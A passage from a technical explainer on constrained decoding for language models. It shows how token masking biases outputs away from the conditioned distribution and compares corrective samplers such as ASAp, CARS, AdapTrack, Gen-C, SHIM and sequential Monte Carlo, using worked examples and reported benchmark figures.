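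The weights restore the uniform distribution. The average weight of a masked sample is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1 = 17/32, which is Z. This holds in general, so we can estimate Z by averaging the weights of masked samples.

Masking is exact if every valid text has the same weight, however small that weight is. This is why it is exact for the earlier constraint that 30 fair bits must all be 1, even though it removes half the probability at every step.

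*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures distortion differently, as distance from the base model rather than from the target. This distance is large whenever the base model gives the allowed tokens little total probability. The paper's example is a JSON object with a single slot for an answer, where the grammar fixes the braces, quotation marks and field name before the slot. The base model may give this opening very low probability, but every valid text starts with it, so it multiplies every weight by the same factor. If the answers are worse in this format than in free text, exact conditioning on the format wouldn't fix that.

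### When most of the model's texts are already valid

Masking can't do much harm to the proportions if the base model rarely breaks the constraint. Each m(u) is at most 1, so masking gives every valid text at least as much probability as the base model does. The target gives a valid text p(x)/Z. Added up over all valid texts, the target can therefore exceed masking by at most 1 − Z, which means that

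total variation distance between masking and target ≤ 1 − Z.

If 99% of the texts a model generates for a prompt are valid, masking produces a distribution within 0.01 of the target. In the five-bit example, the bound is 15/32, only slightly above the true distance of 15/34. For the SQLite grammar, which only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied, the bound is about 0.996, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The best argument for masking in everyday use is that a capable model already writes correct JSON nearly every time. The mask then only has to correct rare slips, so it adds little time and barely reduces accuracy. Describing the format in the prompt also helps because it raises Z, although it changes the target distribution. Masking causes problems when the constraint requires something to which the model assigns low probability.

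### A function that no longer exists

Li and colleagues show how this happens in ordinary code completion. A programmer using PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, with probability 57.44%, is the function matrix_rank, which this version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21%, is the correct function, linalg.matrix_rank. The model gives only 0.20% to matrix_power, which exists but computes something else.

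Masking allows the token "matrix" because matrix_power starts with it. The model picks this token 60.46% of the time, nearly always as the start of matrix_rank. After "matrix_", it gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks "rank", and almost all the remaining probability goes to "power". Masking therefore produces matrix_power 57.70% of the time and the correct function, linalg.matrix_rank, only 20.12% of the time. Under the target distribution, linalg.matrix_rank would be almost a hundred times as likely as matrix_power.

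Blocking invalid tokens leaves only 0.41% of the probability after "matrix_", so a sample that continues with "power" has a weight of at most 0.0041. Weighting brings its 57.70% probability back down to about 0.2%.

### How large the distortion is in practice

Park and colleagues made the first systematic measurements in 2024. In one test, they prompted a model for a binary string ending in 1, with and without the five-bit grammar. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without the grammar, but only 30% did with masking, because the sampler was so often forced to output 00000.

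Their main experiment used Mistral-7B on 15 string-manipulation problems, 15 problems about bit vectors and 6 problems that asked for the grammatical structure of an English sentence. For each problem they drew 2,000 samples with masking and 2,000 with ASAp, a sampler that learns from its earlier outputs which prefixes tend to fail. Masking didn't get any closer to the target as the samples accumulated, as one would expect from a method with a fixed bias. Park and colleagues also compared an average over each sampler's outputs with its value under the target. The squared errors, summed over the problems, were:

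| Problems | Masking | ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| Strings (15) | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| Bit vectors (15) | 1.852 | 0.802 |
| Sentence structure (6) | 0.109 | 0.159 |

Masking produced fewer correct programs than ASAp on some problems and more on others. On one string problem, 12 of the 2,000 masked programs were correct, compared with 1,588 from ASAp. On another, masking got 363 right and ASAp 69. On average, across the problems that both could solve, ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often for bit vectors but 73% less often for strings. Masking's bias can improve correctness by chance, as it did on the problem with 363 correct programs, where masking happened to favour the most likely output. The string results don't show that the target distribution is worse for strings, since ASAp was still far from the target on some of those problems.

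Park and colleagues saw no clear change in the distortion after fine-tuning the model on the task, which might have removed it by making valid outputs more common. On two bit-vector problems held out of the training data, masking's summed error was 0.677 and ASAp's was 0.051.

Later measurements of the distortion range from negligible to almost total. Nie and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B generate balanced strings of 16 brackets, nested at most three deep. The total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. This case is extreme, because without a mask the model writes a valid string only about once in ten million tries. Another of their experiments with the same grammar gave 0.418. For small JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.174 to 0.681. The small size of these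 formats makes it possible to compute the target exactly.

Özgü and colleagues found much smaller distortions with Mistral-7B. The KL divergence from the target to masking ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 over 14 bit-vector grammars, and was below 0.1 for half of them. For four SQL queries, it ranged from 0.060 to 0.418. These figures are probably too low, because they cover only the valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the base model, with both distributions rescaled to those texts. This mostly leaves out valid texts that the base model almost never writes, such as matrix_power, and masking distorts the distribution most by overproducing such texts.

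Many serving systems combine masking with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Speculative decoding alone speeds up generation without changing the large model's distribution, but Nie and colleagues prove that with a mask, it reproduces the masked distribution instead of the target. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples were within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

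### What the distortion costs

Software testing is one use where the proportions matter directly. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* used Llama-3.1-8B to write 100 SQLite test files with each of several methods, then ran a program that randomly mutates test files for an hour from each set. The runs that started from masked files covered 28.26% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 33.70% for files from the best sampler that corrects for masking. For a library that reads XML, the figures were 10.67% and 12.81%. Closeness to the target distribution doesn't explain all of this gain, because among the corrected samplers, those closer to the target covered slightly less code.

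Li and colleagues measured how much blocking harms single answers. Their method, AdapTrack, goes back and changes earlier tokens when the mask removes much of the probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B when each method takes the most likely permitted token. The first row uses 419 TensorFlow functions whose names became longer in version 2, and the second uses code from 1,000 real files. HumanEval and MBPP are standard sets of small programming problems, here in TypeScript.

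| Task | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Functions in real files | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

For function names, masking is much better than no constraint because it rules out functions that don't exist, but it often misses the valid answer that the model ranks highest. For whole programs, the differences are small, and masking alone gives no benefit. Li and colleagues chose the functions in the first two rows because they cause this problem with masking, so the large gains in those rows aren't typical of code completion.

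### Dead ends

Blocking invalid tokens guarantees valid output only if generation ends and the parser is exact. A dead end is a prefix that passes the check even though it cannot be completed into valid text.

Length limits are a common cause of dead ends. Suppose a model writes four brackets, choosing between "(" and ")" with equal probability, and the result must be balanced. A parser that ignores the limit blocks a closing bracket only when there is nothing to close. It therefore allows "(((", which can't be balanced in one more step, and an opening bracket in the last position. Under this mask, the output is balanced with probability only 3/8. A parser that also counts the remaining positions avoids dead ends, and in this small case it also gives the two valid strings, "(())" and "()()", the correct probability of 1/2 each.

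For richer constraints, such as the knapsack constraint, an exact check may take too much computation or be impossible. Checkers for programming languages with complex type systems have to accept some invalid programs or reject some valid ones.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking as a form of backtracking that returns only to just before an error. This works when another token at the same position leads to a valid text. At a dead end, no such token exists, so the program has to go back further, start again or return an invalid text.

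The weights remain correct even when some samples reach dead ends. A text that fails gets weight zero, and each valid text is still weighted by the product of the probabilities left after blocking at each step. But the checker must never block a prefix of a valid text, because that text would then never be sampled and reweighting could not restore it.

### Checkers that block valid text

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a checker blocks valid programs in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. They compared masked and unmasked generation of TypeScript with six models, using a checker that enforces syntax and types. In nearly every setting, masking lowered the share of programs that passed all tests. On HumanEval, the share fell from 82.3% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 35.7% to 32.0% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. When sampling was more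 random, masking helped the weaker models write code that compiles, but it didn't make more of their programs correct.

The checker didn't support some ordinary language features, such as calling a function before defining it. Of 4,231 unmasked programs from Gemma-2-2B that compiled, it would have rejected 982, or 23%. In one of these, the model calls a function isPalindrome and defines it further down. The checker accepts the letters "is" because the built-in function isNaN starts with them, then blocks the rest of the name. The masked program therefore calls isNaN, which tests for something unrelated to palindromes. In other runs, the model repeated the same tokens until it reached the time or length limit.

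The checker wrongly excludes good programs, and masking then samples poorly from those that remain. Exact conditioning on the checker's smaller language would avoid the second error, because after "is" the model is unlikely to complete a program that the checker accepts. The good programs that the checker rejects would still be excluded.

Li and colleagues got milder results with the same type checker. They fixed several bugs in it and restarted generation when a check took longer than a minute, whereas Biagiola and colleagues counted every timeout as a failure. For Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, masking lowered the HumanEval score by about one percentage point with a single greedy attempt. With three random attempts, it raised the chance of at least one correct program from 63% to 71%. The quality of the checker and the handling of timeouts evidently affect the results a great deal.

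To isolate the effect of blocking valid text, Biagiola and colleagues wrote a complete grammar for TOML, a simple configuration file format, and then removed optional features from it. The table gives the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference answer in 100 tasks, with ten runs each.

| Mask | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
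| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

With the complete grammar, masking helped the smallest model most, since about 40% of its unmasked outputs contained errors. The largest model made almost no syntax errors, apart from outputs that ran out of time, so the mask had almost nothing to correct.

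The space before an equals sign has no meaning in TOML, so banning it doesn't limit what a document can express. But the ban reduced the largest model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, and 97% of its outputs ran into the time or length limit. Banning comments had no effect, presumably because the models rarely wrote any in these tasks. The damage depends on how often the mask blocks what the model would otherwise write, so a mask that is harmless for one model can severely degrade another's output.

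Fine-tuning the model to suit the checker recovers part of the loss. Biagiola and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward for writing TypeScript programs that the checker accepts. Its HumanEval score with masking rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, while its score without masking stayed at about 82%.

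## Can repeated sampling undo the distortion?

Repeated sampling can undo the distortion without changing the language model, because the sampler can measure how much probability the mask removes at each step of a text. It can store these amounts to choose better tokens in later samples, or use them to decide whether to keep the current text. Some of these methods are exact from the first text, some become exact only in the limit, and some never do. All take extra computation, which can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

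### Recording where texts fail

ASAp, the sampler that Park and colleagues compared with masking, replaces the unknown completion probability c(u) with an upper bound b(u). It begins as ordinary masking, with a bound of 1 for every prefix that the parser allows and 0 for every prefix that it blocks. ASAp draws each next token a with probability proportional to p(a | u) × b(ua). When the text is finished, it works back from the end and recalculates the bound for every prefix of that text:

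b(u) = Σ p(a | u) × b(ua), summed over all next tokens a.

In the five-bit example, the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. If the first sample is 00000, b(0000) falls to 1/2, because only a 0 can follow 0000. Then b(000) falls to 1/4, b(00) to 1/8 and b(0) to 1/16, which is the exact completion probability. The next sample therefore starts with 0 with the correct probability, 1/17. If the first sample starts with 1 instead, no bound changes, because the mask removed nothing.

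Park and colleagues prove that b(u) never falls below c(u) and converges to it as samples accumulate. The difference between them is the probability of invalid continuations that no sample has yet revealed. ASAp produces only valid texts, but their proportions become exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Before ASAp converges, its samples can be further from the target distribution than masking's. Suppose a text starts with A or B with equal probability, and each start has a single valid ending, which the model writes with probability 0.01 after A and 0.0001 after B. Under the target distribution, the text starts with A 99% of the time, but under masking it does so 50% of the time. If ASAp's first sample starts with A, its upper bound on the probability of a valid ending falls to 0.01 for A but stays at 1 for B. The second sample then starts with A only 1% of the time.

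ASAp can converge slowly in practice. Park and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, since on some problems the KL divergence from the target had barely improved after 2,000 samples. For the SQLite test files, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that 100 texts from ASAp were further from the target by this measure than masked texts were. The bookkeeping can also be slow. When Özgü and colleagues ran ASAp on a full SQL grammar, a single text took about 84 minutes because the program tracked every possible parse separately.

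### Rejecting texts instead of forcing them to be valid

ASAp is biased because it forces a valid ending onto texts that the model would have completed invalidly. Adaptive rejection sampling keeps a similar record but discards such texts. It samples from the base model with all known invalid prefixes removed, and if the text is still invalid, it records the failure and starts again.

This method is exact from the first accepted text. Let R be the probability that remains after removing the known invalid prefixes. The next draw is then a particular valid text x with probability p(x)/R. Since R is the same for every valid text, valid texts are drawn in the correct proportions whatever the record contains. The acceptance rate is Z/R, which rises as R falls towards Z.

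Older versions record only the prefix that failed. CARS, the version by Parys and colleagues, also records every token that the parser would have blocked at any step, even if the text is valid. In the five-bit example, drawing 00000 rules out 01, 001, 0001 and 00001, which raises the acceptance rate from 53% to 100%. In some of their software-testing tasks, the older version still rejected more than 99% of texts after 1,000 samples, while CARS rejected 70–95% after 100.

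Parys and colleagues also prove that the average amount of probability removed per draw never increases. A user can therefore stop updating the record once the gains become small, and the samples stay exact. CARS can also skip the parser's check wherever it would take too long, but this leads to more rejections.

Rejection can also speed up the choice of a single token. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so a slow checker can't test them all at every step. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) draw a token from the model, check it, and, if it is invalid, remove it and draw again. The accepted token has exactly the masked distribution, so this saves checks but doesn't correct the distortion.

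The rejections do, however, help to estimate the correction. The importance weight of a masked text is the product of m(u), the probability left after masking, over all its steps. To estimate m(u), the sampler continues drawing until it has found a valid token twice. If r is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the total number of rejections, the estimate is (1 − r)/(n + 1). After a first 0 in the five-bit example, where m(u) is 1/2, the estimate is 1 with probability 1/4, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1/4 with probability 1/2, so its average equals m(u). Lipkin and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average in general, so it can replace the exact value in the weight.

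### Going back part of the way

Starting again discards the whole text because of one bad token. AdapTrack, by Li and colleagues, goes back only as far as it needs to. It keeps upper bounds as ASAp does, but updates them while it is still writing. After each update it reconsiders the earlier tokens, and keeps each one with probability

(its probability under the new bounds) / (its probability under the old bounds).

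If AdapTrack rejects a token, it draws a different one and continues from there. In the PyTorch example, once the mask has blocked "rank", the new bounds lower the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%, so AdapTrack keeps "matrix" less than 1% of the time and otherwise tries another function name.

For the five bits, a first 0 has probability 1/2 and must then pass four of these checks, with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The product of the five probabilities is 1/17, so AdapTrack gives 00000 the correct probability from the first sample. The general guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues prove that the proportions are correct only among the texts that the sampler has already explored.

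They repeated Park and colleagues' experiments and found an average KL divergence of 9.97 for AdapTrack, 11.46 for masking and 11.90 for ASAp. Each figure includes an unknown constant that depends on the problem, so only the differences between methods are meaningful. Most of the gain came from the string and sentence-structure problems. On the bit-vector problems, the divergence was 7.04 for AdapTrack and 7.13 for masking.

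When completing TensorFlow function names, AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking did if the familiar names were valid, and about 60% more often if the names had changed. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit. But these completions took only about 5 to 15 calls each, so the figures are weak evidence of how many extra calls long texts would need.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* gives up exactness to save computation. Its sampler reconsiders earlier tokens only after the model has drawn an invalid one, so the checker never has to test the rest of the vocabulary. The sampler then removes the failed prefix from the distribution and goes through the text from the beginning, keeping each token with probability equal to the ratio of its new probability to its old one, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. One failure barely changes the distribution,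 so the sampler usually keeps most of the text.

Suppose a model writes AA, AB, BA and BB with equal probability, and AA is forbidden. The target gives each remaining text probability 1/3, while masking gives AB probability 1/2. The compromise gives AB probability 5/12, halfway between the two. AB is still too common because the correction isn't triggered when the model writes AB directly.

The table compares this compromise with masking and with restarting after every error. The paper calls the last method ASAp, but in this form it is a kind of adaptive rejection sampling. In the writing task, Mistral-7B had to avoid a given vowel, and human raters judged the text's quality regardless of whether it avoided the vowel. In the coding task, a checker looked for calls to functions that don't exist. The coding results cover only the problems on which the methods gave different outputs.

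| | Writing: quality (1 to 5) | Writing: model calls per token | Coding: correct programs | Coding: model calls per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.68 | 1.0 | 21.4% | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1.0 | 22.1% | 1.01 |
| Compromise | 4.52 | 4.2 | 25.9% | 1.08 |
| Starting again | 1.72 | 321 | 26.1% | 1.56 |

Avoiding a vowel is hard because almost every phrase contains one. Starting again often reached its limit of 2,000 model calls after a few words, and masking produced misspellings such as "unches" for "inches". In the coding task, errors were rare, so the exact method was practical and the compromise did almost as well with less computation.

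### Revising a finished text

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* corrects masking by revising a complete text several times. The sampler begins with a masked text x and repeats three steps:

1. Choose a random point in x and delete everything after it.
2. Write a new ending under masking, which gives a text y.
3. Replace x with y with the probability below, and otherwise keep x.

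The probability is the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, a standard rule for sampling by random changes. Let r(x→y) be the chance that cutting and regrowing x produces y. Then

acceptance probability = min(1, [g(y) × r(y→x)] / [g(x) × r(x→y)]).

Both g(x) and g(y) contain the factor 1/Z, which cancels, so the sampler can use the base probabilities p(x) and p(y) instead. The remaining terms come from the masked token probabilities, which the sampler also has.

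Every intermediate text is valid because it was generated with masking, provided that masking doesn't reach a dead end. To see why the limit is exact, suppose the current text already follows the target distribution. The probability of being at x and moving to y is g(x) × r(x→y) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of g(x) × r(x→y) and g(y) × r(y→x). Swapping x and y doesn't change it, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays at the target. If the cut can fall at the beginning, any valid text can turn into any other in one step, and the distribution converges to the target from any starting point. The paper also proves that an extra step never increases the total variation distance to the target.

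In the simplest version, the cut always falls at the beginning, so each proposal is a new text sampled with masking. The ratio then reduces to that of the two importance weights, w(y)/w(x). In the five-bit example, 00000 has weight 1/16 and every other valid string has weight 1, so the sampler always accepts a move away from 00000 but accepts a move to it only one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 0.5 under masking to 0.266 after one step, 0.069 after five and 0.0590 after ten, close to the correct value of 0.0588.

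This simplest version also did best on the bit-vector problems with Llama-3.1-8B. After ten steps, its KL divergence was on average about a fifth of masking's. Cutting at a uniformly random point reduced the divergence by a factor of 2.1, and cutting preferentially where the model was uncertain reduced it by a factor of 2.4. A likely reason is that masking often goes wrong early, and a cut near the end can't change the early tokens.

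Most of the practical benefit came within a few steps. On the SQLite test files, the version that cuts where the model is uncertain made about a third of its ten-step gain in code coverage after two steps and about four fifths after five. Each step can take as much computation as writing a new text. Parys and colleagues object that users have no principled way to know how many steps are enough, a problem that exact rejection avoids.

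### Repairing an unconstrained draft

In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) propose Gen-C, which first lets the language model write a draft d that ignores the constraint. For each position, it then computes the probability of every possible token given all the other tokens in the draft, both before and after. Treating the positions as independent gives a simple distribution s_d over texts close to the draft. For the draft "He hates dogs", this distribution would favour sentences that differ by a word or so, such as "He loves dogs".

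Because the positions are independent, Gen-C can condition s_d exactly on many constraints. It translates the constraint into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, multiplies probabilities at the "and" gates and adds them at the "or" gates. Such circuits can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent finite automaton. Gen-C then draws a valid text y from the conditioned distribution.

The repaired texts still have the wrong proportions, so Gen-C gives each one the importance weight

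p(y) × s_y(d) / [p(d) × s_d(y | valid)].

The denominator is the probability of writing the draft d and then repairing it to y. Many drafts can lead to the same y, and adding up their probabilities would be infeasible. The factor s_y(d), the probability of drawing d from the distribution around y, makes that sum unnecessary. It sums to 1 over all drafts, so the weights give each valid text the correct total. Gen-C repeats the procedure several times and picks one of the results with probability proportional to its weight. The output is always valid, and its distribution approaches the exact one as the number of drafts grows.

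Building s_d takes a lot of computation because Gen-C evaluates every sentence that can be made by replacing one token of the draft with another from the vocabulary. For a draft of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about a million sentences.

Ahmed and colleagues report that Llama3-8B with Gen-C solved all the Sudoku puzzles in their test, each with ten empty cells, while GPT-4o mini solved 45%. The result mainly shows that the circuit works. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so these puzzles can't test whether Gen-C samples different valid solutions in the right proportions.

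Their test on toxic language is more informative because it applies the same list of banned words in two ways. Without a constraint, Llama3-8B produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of already toxic prompts. This fell to 32.4% when masking blocked the words and 28.0% with Gen-C. Perplexity was the same for both constrained methods. Masking often leaves the model partway through a hostile sentence with only the swear word missing, and weighting whole texts makes such sentences less likely.

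### When every prefix is new

Most of these tests used short texts. Suppose instead that a text has 20 blocks of five fair bits, and that each block must be one of the 17 valid strings from the five-bit example. The exact next-token rule is as easy to compute as before, because the blocks can be handled separately. But Z is now (17/32)²⁰, or about three in a million, so rejection sampling needs about 312,000 draws per valid text.

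ASAp, CARS and AdapTrack all store their results separately for each prefix. Sampling may show that a second block starting with 0 usually fails after one first block, but this has to be established again for each of the other 16 possible first blocks. By the sixth block there are 17⁵ possible prefixes, about 1.4 million. The regrowth sampler does no better. If it always restarts from the beginning, it needs hundreds of thousands of steps to get close to the target. If it cuts later, it can improve the last blocks, but changing an early block means regrowing everything after it, and masking rarely produces a replacement as good as what was discarded.

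Özgü and colleagues use the parser to share information between prefixes. Many different prefixes leave the parser in the same state, and that state is highly informative about which continuations are still valid. Their method, SHIM, samples 1,000 texts from the unconstrained language model and records the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid. It then fits a small model that estimates the completion probability from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each masked probability by this estimate. Training the small model takes at most five minutes per grammar, and the language model itself doesn't change, unlike in GUARD.

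The table gives averages over the 14 bit-vector grammars with Mistral-7B. For these grammars, SHIM uses logistic regression, a very simple statistical model. Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 texts per grammar because it requires so much computation.

| | KL divergence from the target | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM | 0.038 | 2.52 |

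In a smaller comparison of running times, the regrowth sampler took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text, and CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first one. However, SHIM did worse than masking on an SQL query that combined two tables, with a divergence of 0.375 compared with 0.251 for masking.

SHIM's output is always valid if the parser is exact, but its proportions don't converge to the target however many training texts it uses, because two prefixes with the same parser and lexer states get the same estimates even if the language model would continue them very differently. SHIM also needs enough valid texts in its training set. A set of 1,000 would contain only about four for the SQLite grammar, and almost certainly none for the 20 blocks.

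None of these methods is fast in the worst case, since a sampler that quickly approximated the target for every model and constraint would also solve NP-hard problems. They slow down most when valid continuations are rare and scattered, because a failure then reveals little about other texts. Suppose a model writes 40 fair bits and the checker can detect a failure only at the end. Each failed text then rules out only itself, so a million failures remove about a millionth of the total probability, and the next attempt is hardly more likely to succeed. Masking doesn't help because it can't block anything before the last bit, and the regrowth sampler may never find a valid text to start from.

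## How does sequential Monte Carlo approximate the conditioned distribution?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates several texts in parallel. At intervals, it replaces partial texts that have become unlikely to satisfy the constraint with copies of more promising ones. It needs no record of earlier samples, so it can work even when every prefix is new. Its output approaches the target distribution as the number of parallel texts grows, but a moderate number can be enough only if partial texts give some indication of how they will end.

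### Importance sampling on whole texts

The simplest relative of SMC compares only finished texts. Importance sampling draws N texts from a proposal q, which can be any distribution that is easy to sample and can produce every valid text. It gives each text x the importance weight

w(x) = p(x) × φ(x) / q(x)

and then picks one of the N texts with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposal is token masking, the weight of a valid text is the product of the probabilities left after masking at each step.

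With a single masked text, the sampler has no alternative to choose, so in the five-bit example it returns 00000 half the time instead of the correct 5.9%. This rate falls to 28% with two masked texts and to 7.8% with eight. Some error remains because the sampler must return one of its texts, so if all eight are 00000, it returns 00000 however low their weights are.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of texts importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. In the earlier example, the text has 20 blocks, each of which must be one of the 17 valid five-bit strings. With masking as the proposal, the divergence is 0.47 nats per block, or 9.4 for the whole text, so importance sampling needs roughly e⁹·⁴, or 12,000, masked texts.

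With fewer texts, the weights degenerate, meaning that one or two texts hold nearly all the weight. Masking produces 00000 in about ten of the 20 blocks, and each such block divides the text's weight by 16. Among 100 masked texts, the best will probably have four or five of these blocks. It will outweigh nearly all the others, but it is still a poor sample because texts from the target average only 1.2 such blocks.

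### Extend, weight, resample

SMC applies the same correction during writing. It calls the partial texts particles, starts with N empty ones of weight 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend: for each unfinished particle, draw one more token from the proposal.
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by an incremental weight for the new token.
3. Resample: draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Then give each of them the average of the old weights.

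When every particle has ended, the sampler picks one in proportion to the weights, as in importance sampling.

The incremental weight depends on a score ψ(u) for each prefix u, which serves as a forecast of the finished text's potential. At step t, the particles approximate an intermediate target, in which a prefix of t tokens has probability proportional to p(u) × ψ(u). For a complete text, ψ must equal φ, so the last intermediate target is the real one. Zhao and colleagues give the incremental weight for any proposal and any such scores as

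[p(a | u) / q(a | u)] × [ψ(ua) / ψ(u)].

The first factor corrects for drawing the token a from q instead of the base model. The second raises the weight if the new token improves the forecast and lowers it if the forecast gets worse.

Multiplying the incremental weights over a whole text cancels the intermediate values of ψ. If the empty text has score 1, the product is p(x) × φ(x) / q(x), the same weight as in importance sampling. A bad forecast therefore increases the number of particles SMC needs, but doesn't change the distribution it approaches. The exception, as with masking, is a forecast that gives a score of zero to a prefix that could still become valid.

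### The five-bit example with many particles

Let the proposal be token masking, and let ψ be 1 for every prefix that the mask allows. The incremental weight is then the probability left after masking. It is 1/2 each time a bit is added to a string that starts with 0, because the mask blocks the 1. Otherwise it is 1. With very many particles, random variation is negligible, and the shares are as follows.

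| Token | Share starting with 0 before resampling | Average incremental weight | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 9/10 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 17/18 | 1/17 |

At the second token, for example, the half of the particles starting with 0 have weight 1/2 and the other half have weight 1, so the first group holds a third of the total weight. Its final share is 1/17, which is exactly its probability under the conditioned distribution. The average weights at each step multiply to 17/32, which is Z.

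Before the last step, the shares are correct probabilities under the intermediate targets, which reflect only the violations the mask has blocked so far, but not under the final target, where a first 0 always has probability 1/17.

### One run with eight particles

With few particles, chance matters a great deal. The table shows one possible run that resamples after tokens 2, 3 and 4.

| Token | Particles after extending | Average weight | Particles after resampling |
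|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (five), 1 (three) | 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | 00 (five), 10, 11 (two) | 0.6875 | 00 (three), 10 (three), 11 (two) |
| 3 | 000 (three), 100, 101 (two), 110 (two) | 0.8125 | 000, 100 (two), 101 (three), 110 (two) |
| 4 | 0000, 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 (two), 1100, 1101 | 0.9375 | 1000 (two), 1001, 1011 (three), 1101 (two) |
| 5 | 10000, 10001, 10010, 10110, 10111 (two), 11010, 11011 | 1 | unchanged |

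The run loses 00000 at the fourth token, but even eight exact samples would contain it only about 0.5 times on average. The loss of diversity is more serious. Six of the eight final strings start with 10, although the target gives 10 and 11 the same probability, and all six descend from the one particle that was 10 after two tokens. Particles from one run share their beginnings, so they are not independent samples. For many varied texts, it is better to run the algorithm many times than to take every particle from one run.

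The product of the average weights is 0.524, close to the true Z of 0.531.

### What the theory guarantees

A single run's estimate of Z can be far off, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals Z for any number of particles. Zhao and colleagues explain that this holds for any proposal and intermediate targets, as long as the final target is correct.

The samples have a weaker guarantee. Their distribution approaches the target as the number of particles grows, but with a fixed number it is generally biased, for the same reason as in importance sampling. This bias disappears as more runs are pooled if each run's output is weighted by that run's estimate of Z, which gives little weight to runs where every particle fit the constraint poorly.

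In the 20-block text, resampling greatly reduces the variance of the estimate of Z. If SMC resamples 100 particles after every block, the standard deviation of its estimate is about 41% of Z. With 100 masked texts and no resampling, it is about 32 times Z. Resampling removes most of the surplus 00000 blocks as they appear, so the estimate doesn't depend on drawing a text in which all 20 blocks came out well by chance.

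The estimate of Z also lets us compare samplers when the target is unknown. The average of its logarithm is at most log Z, and the gap between the two is at least the KL divergence from the sampler's output distribution to the target. Since log Z is the same for every sampler, a higher average means a lower upper bound on this divergence.

### When to resample

Resampling also reduces diversity among the particles. Even if eight particles have equal weights, drawing eight with replacement drops about a third of them by chance. After about fifteen such rounds, all eight typically descend from one particle.

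Most implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is N if all weights are equal and 1 if one particle holds all the weight. After the second token in the eight-particle run, five particles have weight 1/2 and three have weight 1, so the effective sample size is 5.5² / 4.25, or about 7.1. There is no agreed threshold. Chan and colleagues resample below 0.9N, which is 7.2 here, so they would have resampled. A threshold of N/3, which is also in use, would have left the particles alone and carried their weights forward.

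The effective sample size depends only on the weights of the existing particles. If all eight started with 0, their weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be 8, the maximum, even though every particle would end up as the same improbable string.

### Steering large language models

Language researchers had used particle methods since at least 2011, and *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applied them to large language models. In one example, the task is to continue "The Fed says" using no word longer than five letters. Masking alone produces "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and gets stuck, because the mask allows the first five letters of "mortgage" but not the rest. Under SMC, the weight of such a particle collapses when the mask blocks the rest of the word, and resampling replaces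 it with a particle that has shorter words. The SMC continuation began "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

Beam search also keeps several partial texts, but looks for the most probable one. With a wide beam, it continued "The Fed says" with just "no". The model gives this continuation a probability of only about eight in a million, but any particular long sentence is even less probable.

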